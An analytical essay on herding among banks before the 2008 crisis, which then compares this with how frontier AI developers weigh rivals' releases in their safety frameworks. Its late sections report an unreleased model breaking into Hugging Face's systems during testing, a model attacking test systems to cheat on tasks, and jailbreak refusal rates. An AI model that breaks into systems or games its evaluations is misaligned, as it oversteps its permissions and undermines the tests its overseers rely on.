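Bonfim and Kim (2012), in *Liquidity risk in banking*, studied the 500 largest banks in Europe and North America from 2002 to 2009, using three measures:

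- loans compared with customer deposits
- lending to other banks compared with borrowing from them
- liquid assets, which a bank can quickly turn into cash, compared with deposits and short-term funding

A simple comparison suggested copying. When other banks in the same country raised their ratio of loans to deposits by 10 percentage points, a bank raised its own by about 2 points. The result for liquid assets was similar. Bonfim and Kim then predicted each rival's ratio from characteristics such as its size and profitability, and used the predictions as an instrument. After this correction, none of the three effects they estimated was statistically distinguishable from zero.

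That is weaker evidence against copying than it may seem. For liquid assets, the estimate barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.22, but it became so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from strong imitation to its opposite. The instrument is also doubtful because rivals' profits partly reflect the national economy, which affects the bank directly.

Bonfim and Kim found herding among the largest banks. In the top quarter of banks by size in each country, a bank's ratio of lending to borrowing in the interbank market moved by about 8 points for every 10-point change among its peers. The other two measures showed no clear effect in this group. Bonfim and Kim tested all three measures under five definitions of a large bank. Five of the fifteen estimates were significant at the 10 percent level, four of them positive and one negative. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results,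 so large banks probably influenced one another, but the pattern is uneven.

The published version, *Liquidity Risk and Collective Moral Hazard* (Bonfim and Kim, 2019), reports "strong and robust evidence of peer effects" in how banks manage liquidity risk, a stronger claim than the draft made. Such a large change between draft and publication is a reason to treat the size of the effect as unsettled.

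*Strategic complementarity in banks' funding liquidity choices and financial stability* (Silva, 2016) uses a more convincing instrument, the funding of parent companies that own banks in other countries. A parent influences how its foreign subsidiary funds itself but has no connection with the subsidiary's local competitors. If the parent's funding changes, the subsidiary's follows, and a local competitor's then changes too, the competitor is probably reacting to the subsidiary. This inference could still be wrong if the same disturbance in world markets reached the parent and the competitor separately.

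Silva applied the method to 2,047 commercial banks in 32 countries from 1999 to 2014, comparing each bank with peers of similar size in its own country. The main measure was a score for how far a bank funded hard-to-sell assets with money that could be withdrawn at short notice. The average score was 0.42, and when the average among a bank's peers rose by about 0.1, the bank's own score rose by 0.04 to 0.07. Banks did not respond to banks of similar size abroad.

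Silva found no sign that banks copied one another's leverage. Their ratios of equity to assets didn't respond to their peers' ratios, whichever definition of capital or peer group Silva used. One likely reason is that regulators had long set minimum levels of capital but had mostly not regulated liquidity, so banks had less freedom to copy one another on capital than on liquidity. The sample excludes investment banks and bank holding companies, so the result does not rule out copying among the five firms whose leverage rose most.

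### Reasons for following other banks

Silva also found that large and small banks each followed the funding choices of banks in their own size group, but small banks did not follow large ones. If banks had followed one another mainly to learn, small banks should have paid attention to their large competitors, which had bigger research departments. Silva concluded that learning probably played little part, but warned that the results did not prove any one theory. Small and large banks often do different kinds of business, so a small bank may have had little to learn from a large one.

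Banks also followed rivals that were taking more risk much more strongly than rivals that were cutting back. In a later version of the paper, *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability* (Silva 2019), the effect appears only when competitors are taking more risk. Learning does not easily explain this, because a rival's decision to cut back is also evidence about how dangerous the risk is. Competitive pressure explains it better. A cautious bank loses customers when a rival uses cheap short-term money to offer cheaper loans, but it loses nothing when the rival becomes cautious too. Banks with low profits followed their peers more closely, as one would expect under such pressure.

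Gaggl and Valderrama (2014), in *Did Banks Lend in Herds During 2000–2008?*, studied loans rather than funding, using monthly records of lending by 316 Austrian banks to 6,815 companies. When other banks' average lending to a company rose by €1,000 in one month, a bank lent that company about €116 more in the next. Using the previous month's lending avoids part of the reflection problem, because a bank's later loans cannot have caused its rivals' earlier ones.

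The €116 is probably an upper estimate of copying, because it may include delayed reactions to the same news. A company that wins a large contract may borrow from one bank in March and another in April. Gaggl and Valderrama controlled for each company's finances, but they used annual accounts, which would miss such an event.

They also grouped borrowers by how likely they were to default. Banks increasingly followed one another into the same risk classes between the third quarters of 2003 and 2005, when interest rates were very low. The loans were ordinary business loans, so banks could end up with similar risks even without the complex, poorly understood securities that many people blame for the similarity of their losses.

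In *Regulatory discretion and banks' pursuit of "safety in similarity"*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Stever and Wilcox (2007) tested a different motive. They proposed that regulators are more lenient with banks when the whole industry is in trouble, which gives each bank a reason to resemble the others. For example, after Mexico defaulted in 1982, American officials did not make banks set aside large reserves against their Latin American loans, apparently because doing so might have made some of the biggest banks look insolvent. Banks began to recognize the losses on a large scale only in 1987, when they had more capital.

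Stever and Wilcox studied the 30 largest American banks from 1976 to 2005. They found that when the industry was weak, banks reported smaller loan losses than their own condition would suggest. Banks also became more alike at such times, while nonbank financial companies showed almost no such tendency. A recession that hits every bank's loans could produce some of the similarity, but it would not explain why banks reported smaller losses.

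This theory fits the years before 2008 poorly. If Stever and Wilcox are right, banks should have grown less alike in 2005 and 2006, when they were reporting strong profits. Instead, many of them built up the same mortgage exposures. Regulators' leniency may help explain how banks behave once a crisis has begun, but explaining the boom requires a motive that operates in good times.

### Why failing together can pay

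*Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models how the prospect of a shared rescue gives banks a motive to take the same risks. The government in the model would like to promise in advance not to rescue any bank, because the promise would make banks more careful. But banks know that the government will have good reason to break the promise if they fail together.

A small example shows how this affects a bank's choice. Two banks must each pick a bet that succeeds 90 percent of the time and then pays the bank's owners $10 billion. They can pick the same bet, in which case they succeed or fail together, or two unrelated ones. If a bank fails alone, its owners get nothing, and the surviving bank buys it cheaply and gains $2 billion. If both fail, a rescue leaves each bank's owners with $4 billion. On average, the owners of each bank receive:

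| | No rescue | Rescue if both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated bets | $9.18 billion | $9.22 billion |
| Same bet | $9.00 billion | $9.40 billion |

Without a rescue, each bank does better by betting differently from the other, because it may get the chance to buy a failed rival. A rescue makes it better for both to make the same bet. The chance that both fail then rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, even though neither bank has chosen a riskier bet. A bank even does better by joining a bet the other has already chosen, with an 88 percent chance of success, than by taking a separate bet with a 90 percent chance.

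The example works only if the rescue leaves something for the people who choose the bet. If the government pays depositors and lenders but leaves the owners with nothing, the owners have no direct reason to prefer that their bank fail when others do. They may still benefit before any failure, because lenders who expect a rescue will charge the bank lower interest.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, considered help that reaches every bank at once, such as very low interest rates. Suppose such help costs the public $30 billion, and each bank that runs out of cash would otherwise do $10 billion of damage. The central bank helps only if more than three banks are in trouble. A bank that relies on overnight loans while its rivals are careful will therefore get no help, but if nine rivals rely on overnight loans, a tenth bank can expect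 to share in the help, and a reserve of safe assets would only reduce its profits. Farhi and Tirole propose a minimum liquidity requirement, with supervisors checking the quality of the assets that banks count towards it.

The statistical evidence only partly fits these models. Banks followed others in their own country but not abroad, which is consistent with expecting a rescue, since a national government or central bank usually decides on one. But banks also competed mainly with others in their own country, which could also explain the pattern. The largest banks showed the clearest herding in Bonfim and Kim's draft. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, however, small banks have the stronger reason to herd, because a government might rescue a large bank even if it failed alone.

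Other research links expected rescue to leverage more directly. Silva describes a study of 90 countries by Mariathasan and colleagues, who found that banks held less capital when they seemed likely to receive government support, and also when their competitors did. The response to competitors' support may be due to competitive pressure, since a government-backed rival can borrow cheaply and undercut other banks.

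Expected rescue is a weak explanation for the investment banks' leverage. Before March 2008 the Federal Reserve did not ordinarily lend to investment banks, yet they had about twice the leverage of the bank holding companies, whose banks could borrow from the Fed. Bonfim and Kim quote Charles Prince's remark about the music when discussing banks that take risks together because they expect a rescue, but his appeal to regulators makes him a poor example.

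### The case for a shared mistake

Many economists think that bad incentives matter less than the fact that people in finance believed house prices would not fall far. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at how about 400 mid-level securitization managers bought and sold their own homes. A manager who knew that mortgage securities were heading for trouble but kept selling them for the bonus should at least have avoided buying a bigger house in 2005.

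On average, the managers neither sold their homes before prices fell nor held back from buying, and they did no better than the lawyers and stock analysts the economists compared them with. Some groups of managers were especially eager to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones. People have many reasons to move house, and these managers did not set their firms' strategy. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the people making mortgage securities privately expected a crash.

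Because the test shows what the managers believed, it is strong evidence against reputational herding by managers with private doubts, and against the view that competitive pressure fully explains the mortgage business. It does not show why they held that belief, so it cannot distinguish an independent mistake from an information cascade. A manager who had studied the price record and one who had taken comfort from everyone else's confidence would both have bought a house.

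In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue more broadly that borrowers and investors acted sensibly given what they believed about house prices, but that the belief was wrong. They cite a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005 in which analysts estimated losses on subprime mortgages under several paths for house prices. In the worst case, labeled a meltdown, prices fell 5 percent a year for three years and the loans lost about 17 percent. The analysts understood that falling prices would do great damage, but they gave the meltdown only a 5 percent chance. At that probability it adds less than 1 percentage point to the expected loss, whereas a 50 percent chance would add more than 8.

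This explains much of the conduct at Citigroup and UBS, where traders trusted the super senior tranches. It explains less about the leveraged loans that Prince thought unwise or the S&P staff who held back a stricter model to protect market share, because Prince and the S&P staff had doubts and went ahead anyway.

A mistake about house prices also does not fully explain the leverage. A firm that was confident in its mortgage bonds could still have kept more equity in case it was wrong about something else, and it could have financed the bonds with longer loans instead of overnight ones. The investment banks' leverage had been almost as high in 1998, well before the housing boom peaked, so their willingness to operate with so little capital did not begin with a belief about house prices.

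## Firms that withdrew early, and how the boom ended

A bank that takes a risk because its rivals do should become more cautious when one of them stops. Several firms stopped or cut back while the market for mortgage CDOs was still growing, so how the others reacted helps show whether firms were learning from one another.

### AIG stops insuring subprime CDOs

AIG's Financial Products division sold credit default swaps on super senior tranches. These contracts worked like insurance, letting a bank keep a tranche and pass the risk of default to AIG. In *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010), Cassano, who ran the division, said that his head trader began to worry in mid-2005 that new subprime deals were riskier than old ones. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Andrew Forster, an executive in the division, wrote in a July 2005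 e-mail that "everyone we have talked to says they are worried" but that he regularly saw deals full of risky mortgages.

Forster's remark fits poorly with an information cascade, because people were sharing their doubts and doing the deals anyway. The experts AIG's staff consulted generally thought some of the mortgages were bound to fail, but that rising house prices would bail out the borrowers.

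AIG decided at the end of 2005 to stop insuring new CDOs that contained subprime debt, and told dealers in February 2006. Gene Park, who had pushed for the decision, explained that the deals now depended almost entirely on subprime and similar mortgages, that lending standards seemed to be slipping, and that interest rates might rise. He thought AIG was earning too little for the risk of a crash, though he later said he had not been predicting one.

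AIG's withdrawal was incomplete. The company continued for months to finish deals already under way, and it left its existing contracts almost entirely unhedged because Cassano's team believed the older mortgages were sound. Those contracts later caused the company's collapse.

### How the dealers replaced AIG

If the dealers who received AIG's notice had been relying on other firms' judgement, they should have taken it seriously. In the cascade example, two early acceptances put the chance of safety at 75 percent. If AIG's judgement is right 70 percent of the time, its exit lowers that chance to 56 percent. A bank with unfavourable evidence of its own would then put the chance at 36 percent and decline.

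Even a small change in the estimated chance of a crash should have affected a bank's decision to hold a super senior tranche. If a tranche earns 0.2 percent a year after funding costs and would lose 40 percent of its value in a crash, the holder breaks even when the chance of a crash is 0.5 percent a year. A bank that raised its estimate from 0.25 percent to 1 percent after hearing AIG's reasons should have stopped taking on such tranches.

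Park said an investment banker told him that others would replace AIG the day it dropped out. Merrill Lynch, AIG's third-largest customer for these swaps, turned to specialist bond insurers. That summer Merrill's managers noticed that Citigroup was keeping more super senior tranches at very thin margins, which let it offer better returns to buyers of the riskier tranches. Merrill responded by keeping more super senior tranches too, increasingly without insurance.

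Merrill disregarded AIG when it stopped but followed Citigroup when it went further. If Merrill had been learning from other firms, both should have influenced it. Competitive pressure explains the difference, because Citigroup could take Merrill's deals and AIG could not. Silva found the same pattern in banks' funding.

Citigroup's treasury department had stopped the CDO desk from writing more liquidity puts, so the desk kept tranches on the bank's own books. It calculated that the tranches held for trading needed almost no regulatory capital, because their prices hardly moved. UBS, still trying to catch up with the leaders in fixed income, also kept adding to its holdings.

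Dealers could easily overlook that outside investors were leaving, because CDOs bought one another's tranches. CDO managers were the only buyers of Neo, a Merrill deal. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission described an understanding across Wall Street: "you buy my BBB tranche and I'll buy yours."

### What rivals could see of other exits

PIMCO, one of the country's largest investment funds, was the most open about withdrawing. It announced that it would manage no new CDOs, and Scott Simon, a managing director, told an industry conference that the rating agencies' methods were too lenient for new kinds of mortgage. An executive at Maxim Group, which also managed CDOs, replied that pulling out of a viable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the other six were downgraded to junk.

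JPMorgan Chase played only a limited part in mortgage CDOs, which gave rivals less to react to than an announced departure would have. But it had not avoided subprime lending entirely. It was the main lender to Ownit, a subprime mortgage company partly owned by Merrill, and Ownit closed in December 2006 after JPMorgan cut off its funding, according to *US subprime loans face trouble* (2006). Merrill, which had announced three months earlier that it was buying another subprime lender, First Franklin, almost certainly noticed this. At the end of the year Merrill told its staff to reduce credit risk, but by then it had too many deals under way.

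The Swiss Federal Banking Commission did not name the UBS competitors that had begun to cut back by the third quarter of 2006. That December, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside MBS & ABS* (2006) reported that some investment banks were packaging fewer subprime loans, even though Wall Street had rushed to buy companies that made and serviced such loans.

Goldman Sachs made a much larger change, mostly out of public view. In August 2006 it was still selling protection on subprime securities. Raazi (2006), in *Paulson bookings*, recorded a $550 million sale of this protection to Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that was betting against the securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007* reports that in December, after a run of daily losses on the mortgage desk, executives decided to sell what they could, even at a small loss, and repackage the rest. The finance chief, David Viniar,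 considered one important position sensible but "just too big". Goldman Sachs (2017) said it cut its risk because it was uncertain about the housing market, and the e-mails broadly support this.

Goldman was under the same competitive pressure as other banks. A January 2007 presentation, published with Raazi's e-mail, compared its mortgage business with those of seven rivals and listed buying or building a mortgage lender as an opportunity. But Goldman marked down its mortgage holdings as market prices fell, so its losses showed up daily. Citigroup reported its super senior tranches at more than it could have sold them for.

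Goldman kept creating and selling CDOs until August 2007, partly to get rid of its own inventory. A rival judging Goldman by its deals would have thought it still accepted the risk. Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman vice president, advised colleagues to focus on buyers who relied on ratings, since sophisticated hedge funds would want to make the same bet as Goldman. Gary Cohn, the bank's president, denied that it had bet against its clients and said it lost money on home mortgages over the two years of the crisis.

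### People who objected inside firms

Some of the best evidence about the loans stayed inside the firms that had it. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, found in mid-2006 that about 60 percent of the mortgages his division was buying from other lenders did not meet the bank's standards. He warned his managers repeatedly, and in November 2007 he emailed Robert Rubin and three other senior people. Bowen told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he went from supervising 220 people to two, and that the bank cut his bonus and gave him a worse performance review. Rubin said Citigroup had dealt with the warning promptly.

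David Andrukonis, Freddie Mac's chief risk officer, argued in 2004 against buying loans to borrowers who did not have to state their income or assets. Freddie kept buying them, and its chief executive, Richard Syron, later dismissed him. Syron told the Commission that he did so partly because Andrukonis was concerned about relaxing standards to meet Freddie's public mission. He conceded that Andrukonis had foreseen the market better than most.

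Managers in neither account argued that competitors must know something their own expert did not, which is the argument one would expect in a cascade. The treatment of Bowen and Andrukonis would also have discouraged colleagues from speaking up. In September 2006 a Merrill analyst warned that the subprime business could suddenly cut the bank's earnings, and Merrill did nothing. AIG's doubters may have fared better because their division traded in many markets and could give up one product, while Merrill had set out to lead the CDO business.

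### A public price for subprime risk

For much of the boom, sceptics could do little except stay out, which left prices unchanged. That changed in January 2006, when dealers launched the ABX, a family of indices based on credit default swaps. Each series covers 20 subprime deals and has a separate index for each of five ratings, from AAA to BBB– (Fender and Scheicher 2008, *The ABX*). Prices start near 100, so if ten of the 20 bonds in an index became worthless at once, its price would drop to about 50.

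The BBB– index fell in November 2006 and again in December, after Ownit and another lender closed. By 27 February 2007 the newest BBB index had fallen more than 30 points in about six weeks, to 67.12, according to *ABX widening stokes credit fears*. Most traders in London still thought the wider turmoil in credit markets was temporary.

The fall should have alarmed anyone holding the top tranche of a CDO made from such bonds. *The Panic of 2007* (Gorton, 2008) shows a typical structure in which that tranche is 62 percent of the CDO, so the tranches below it can absorb losses of 38 percent. At a price of 67, the bonds had already lost 33 percent of their market value. However, market prices are not forecasts of defaults, and Fender and Scheicher found that fear and a shortage of buyers contributed to the later collapse. The AAA indices also remained close to 100 in June 2007, which may have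 reassured banks that looked only at the rating.

Many investors were already pessimistic about house prices. In a draft Goldman survey from November 2006, with 66 responses, almost 70 percent expected prices to fall by at least 5 percent. Yet most thought that even a nationwide downturn would cause losses of only 4 to 8 percent in subprime pools, enough for partial losses on the lower-rated tranches. By then the shared mistake was more about how far the losses would reach than about whether house prices would fall.

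### The Bear Stearns funds and the downgrades

Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin ran two hedge funds at Bear Stearns that bought mortgage securities with borrowed money. Much of the borrowed money came from repo loans, which are short-term loans secured by the funds' bonds. When the bonds lost value, the lenders could demand more collateral.

In April 2007 Tannin wrote privately that if his analysts' figures were right, "the entire sub-prime market is toast". A few days later he told investors that he was "very comfortable" with the funds' position. Cioffi had moved some of his own money out of the riskier fund that month. A jury later acquitted both men of fraud, but outsiders who took their public confidence as evidence would have been misled.

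Other firms first saw Goldman's opinion clearly in its low valuations, which Cioffi disputed. In June the riskier fund reported a much larger loss than it had first estimated and stopped investors from withdrawing money. The lenders refused to wait for repayment, and Merrill seized collateral but could sell only part of it quickly. Both funds filed for bankruptcy at the end of July.

In the same month the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of subprime securities and warned that more might follow. The hedge fund manager Steve Eisman asked S&P why it had waited, since mortgage delinquencies had been a disaster for months. Investors could already have known most of what the downgrades implied about housing, but the downgrades undermined the ratings that many had relied on instead of examining the bonds.

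Late in July Goldman also demanded collateral from AIG because the tranches AIG insured had lost value. AIG thought Goldman's prices were ridiculously low. Viniar said that Goldman had been willing to sell bonds to AIG at those prices, but Forster would not buy. He feared that prices would drop further, and buying would also have forced AIG to value its own positions at the same level, which would have made its losses harder to deny.

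### Why funding disappeared in August

Banks and other firms had financed many mortgage securities with asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by loans and bonds. More than half of each day's new paper came due within four days. In August 2007 the amount outstanding fell by $190 billion, almost 20 percent, according to *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009).

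The study covered about 350 programmes, the vehicles that issued this debt. It counted a programme as in a run if at least a tenth of its debt fell due in a week and it issued nothing new. About 30 percent of the programmes were in a run within weeks, and few of these recovered.

A lender may join a run even if it thinks the assets are sound. Suppose a programme owes ten lenders $10 million each. Its assets will eventually pay $105 million, but would raise only $90 million in a hurried sale. All ten lenders will be repaid in full if they wait, but if nine withdraw early, they take the whole $90 million and the tenth gets nothing. A lender that expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first.

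Structured investment vehicles and securities arbitrage programmes both had roughly a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage securities without government backing. Investors ran on the structured investment vehicles but not on the arbitrage programmes, whose sponsoring banks typically promised to cover all the debt falling due. Investors evidently cared about being repaid on time as well as about what the assets were worth. Covitz and colleagues also found that programmes' own weaknesses explained only part of the early runs, and that investors withdrew somewhat indiscriminately.

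Gorton, who had designed AIG's model for assessing CDOs, argued that the ABX index showed how far subprime bonds had fallen but not who held the losses. Lenders therefore had reason to distrust almost any borrower. The index and the downgrades were public evidence that destroyed confidence based largely on ratings, and a run followed because short-term lenders could withdraw their money within days.

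The dealers' behaviour fits a broken cascade much less well. Citigroup, Merrill and UBS had received AIG's notice about 18 months before the August panic and had seen months of falling index prices, yet they held more super senior tranches in early 2007 than before. By then they were struggling to sell them, so some of the increase was involuntary. But UBS's fixed income managers, at least, still wanted to expand.

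## What a rival's AI release shows about risk

After 2008, investigators had to work out from e-mails and testimony how much weight banks had given to their rivals' choices. Frontier AI developers have put some of this in writing. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each address what rivals do.

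### The written rules on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, such as cyberattacks. A Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and during development as well if the capability is Critical.

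Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a type of risk if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of what the framework requires of OpenAI and what it only permits.

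A less conspicuous rule probably applies more often. Before a release, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. OpenAI did not commit to publicly acknowledging this routine review.

The framework is also out of date by OpenAI's own standard. In 2025 the company expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, the company rated a model called Astra as Critical.

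Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, takes rivals' models into account in ordinary release decisions. When a model could help someone carry out an attack, DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few protections.

DeepMind does not list rivals' models as a consideration when the danger is that a model might speed up AI research or act against its developers' intentions. The difference makes sense because a criminal can switch to another model if one refuses to help, but a model that doesn't follow its instructions is dangerous whatever rivals have released.

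For security against theft, however, DeepMind may accept less than its recommended level for a model if the protection matches what other developers give to similar models. If every developer judged its security this way, any level they shared would pass, however low. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

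Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

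The change was smaller than it looked, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic. Earlier versions had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI thought it was better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice.

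Anthropic also made some commitments under which a rival's caution can make it stricter. It will aim to meet its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting them too. By contrast, none of the banks' responses to AIG's withdrawal made the banks safer.

### Safe enough, or already dangerous

A developer could argue that a rival would not have released its model unless the risk was acceptable. The developer could also argue that the rival's release lowered the marginal risk of the developer's own release, meaning the harm it would add beyond what is already possible with models others have released.

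These arguments depend on opposite beliefs about the rival's model. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 1 percent a year, and a rival's poorly protected model raises it to 4 percent. A second model, equally capable and equally poorly protected, might raise it only to 4.2 percent, because most of the people who would misuse it already have the first. The increase is only 0.2 percentage points because the rival's model is dangerous. If the second model had come first, or if the rival's model had been safe, the second model would have added about 3 percentage points.

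OpenAI's clause clearly belongs to the marginal-risk argument. The company treats a rival's unprotected release as bad news, saying it could significantly increase the baseline risk. DeepMind's misuse rule works the same way, but its security rule is closer to herding, because whether a level of security is adequate can depend partly on what other developers do.

One developer can reasonably consider marginal risk, but doing so can mislead an industry. If nine more developers each add 0.2 points, the annual risk in the example rises from 4.2 to 6 percent, although each adds little. Two developers with finished models could also each expect the other to release and conclude that its own release would make little difference. Both would then release their models, although neither release would have been harmless alone.

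OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. The rival must already have developed or released its model, so a guess about its plans is not enough. Two developers that both followed the duty to remain more protective also could not keep undercutting each other. But a third developer with no such rule could still adopt very weak safeguards, and the other two would only have to be more protective than that.

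thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic's regular Risk Reports should be candid about a model that poses real risk but adds little to what rivals' models already pose. That would let outsiders see both the 4.2 percent and the 0.2. A developer that published only the smaller number could make a dangerous situation look safe.

### Mythos, Fable and Astra

In 2026 several developers had to decide whether to release models that were unusually good at hacking. In April Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of this ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

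On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic thus released a similar model to the public once it had a way to withhold some of the model's capabilities.

Since February, OpenAI had been releasing models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that its next step up, GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical. By then, it was already dealing with an incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

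OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the grounds for releasing Astra. To measure the danger, OpenAI first tested how well Astra could write attacks for known software flaws, and it scored 100 percent. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

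OpenAI then argued that its safeguards were strong enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also set very hard tasks that a model could cheat on by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, if each attempt were independent. OpenAI therefore also relied on automatic filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organizations, and planned to add paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

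OpenAI did not cite Mythos, Fable or any other rival's model as a reason to think Astra was safe. Its framework required it to announce if it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival, and it made no such announcement. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that it had significantly strengthened its protections.

Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that there was great urgency to advance, and "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He drew no reassurance from rivals' progress.

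No known document shows an AI developer inferring that a risk was safe because a rival had accepted it. This is some evidence that developers did not reason this way, since the companies explained their decisions at length. But they wrote these explanations for the public and regulators, and a company would be unlikely to tell them that it had relied on a competitor's judgement. At Fannie Mae, the best evidence of such reasoning was a remark in a private conversation that an employee later described to investigators.

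### What a release reveals about the developer

Even if developers wanted to learn from one another's releases, they would learn little from the mere fact that a rival had released a model. Suppose the loss from a harmful release would be nine times the gain from a safe one. A developer should then release a model only if it thinks there is at least a 90 percent chance that the model is safe. At 90 percent, the expected gain of 0.9 × 1 equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 9.

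In the cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, one favourable signal is enough to go ahead. A developer that requires 90 percent confidence would need three favourable signals, if it starts from even odds and the signals are independent and each right 70 percent of the time. Its confidence would be 70 percent after one signal, 84 percent after two and 93 percent after three.

If each developer had only one such signal, none would release. The first would hold back regardless of its signal, so the second would learn nothing from its restraint and would hold back too. Copying alone therefore cannot start a series of releases among developers like these. A developer that does release must have better evidence, a lower threshold or too much confidence in its evidence.

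A developer's threshold can be lower than society's when most of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer would bear only a ninth of the loss, its own threshold is 50 percent, while society's is still 90 percent. It could then release after a single favourable signal without misjudging the evidence.

A rival usually cannot tell which explanation is right. Suppose careful developers run three independent tests, each right 70 percent of the time, and release only if all three are favourable. Careless developers release whatever the tests show. A rival that starts from even odds and sees one release, without knowing which kind of developer made it, should conclude:

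| Share of developers that are careless | Chance that the risk is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| One in ten | 77% |
| Half | 57% |
| All | 50% |

A few careless developers make a large difference because they release much more often than careful ones. When one developer in ten is careless, careless developers make 38 percent of all releases. A rival's release is then too weak as evidence to justify another release at a 90 percent threshold.

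Other industries make this kind of inference easier by stating how much risk they accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. When a regulator approves an aircraft, airlines therefore know roughly how much risk the regulator accepted.

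In 2024, AI companies relied on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Current frameworks still leave much to judgement. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Two developers could apply the same words to very different probabilities of harm.

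Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit on AI risk would depend on estimates that are still highly unreliable, and could encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

A rival can learn more from a developer's published reasons for a release than from the release itself. Later actors in a cascade never see such reasons. AI developers publish far more about their tests than banks published about their mortgage holdings, which should make a cascade less likely.

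However, these publications are incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic may both remove sensitive details from their reports, and many results compare a model with its developer's earlier models. Astra's refusal rate shows that it was harder to misuse than Sol on one set of tests, but not how likely a serious attack was after its release.

OpenAI's delay was also informative, because delaying a release is expensive. A careless developer would have had less reason to stop training or spend so much computing power on monitoring. But OpenAI was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, so it may have had reasons to slow down besides its own view of the risk.

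### Why the first to release may be too confident

When several developers could release similar models, the first to do so is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. If five developers make independent and equally noisy estimates of how safe a release would be, the most optimistic estimate will lie, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Economists know the problem from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

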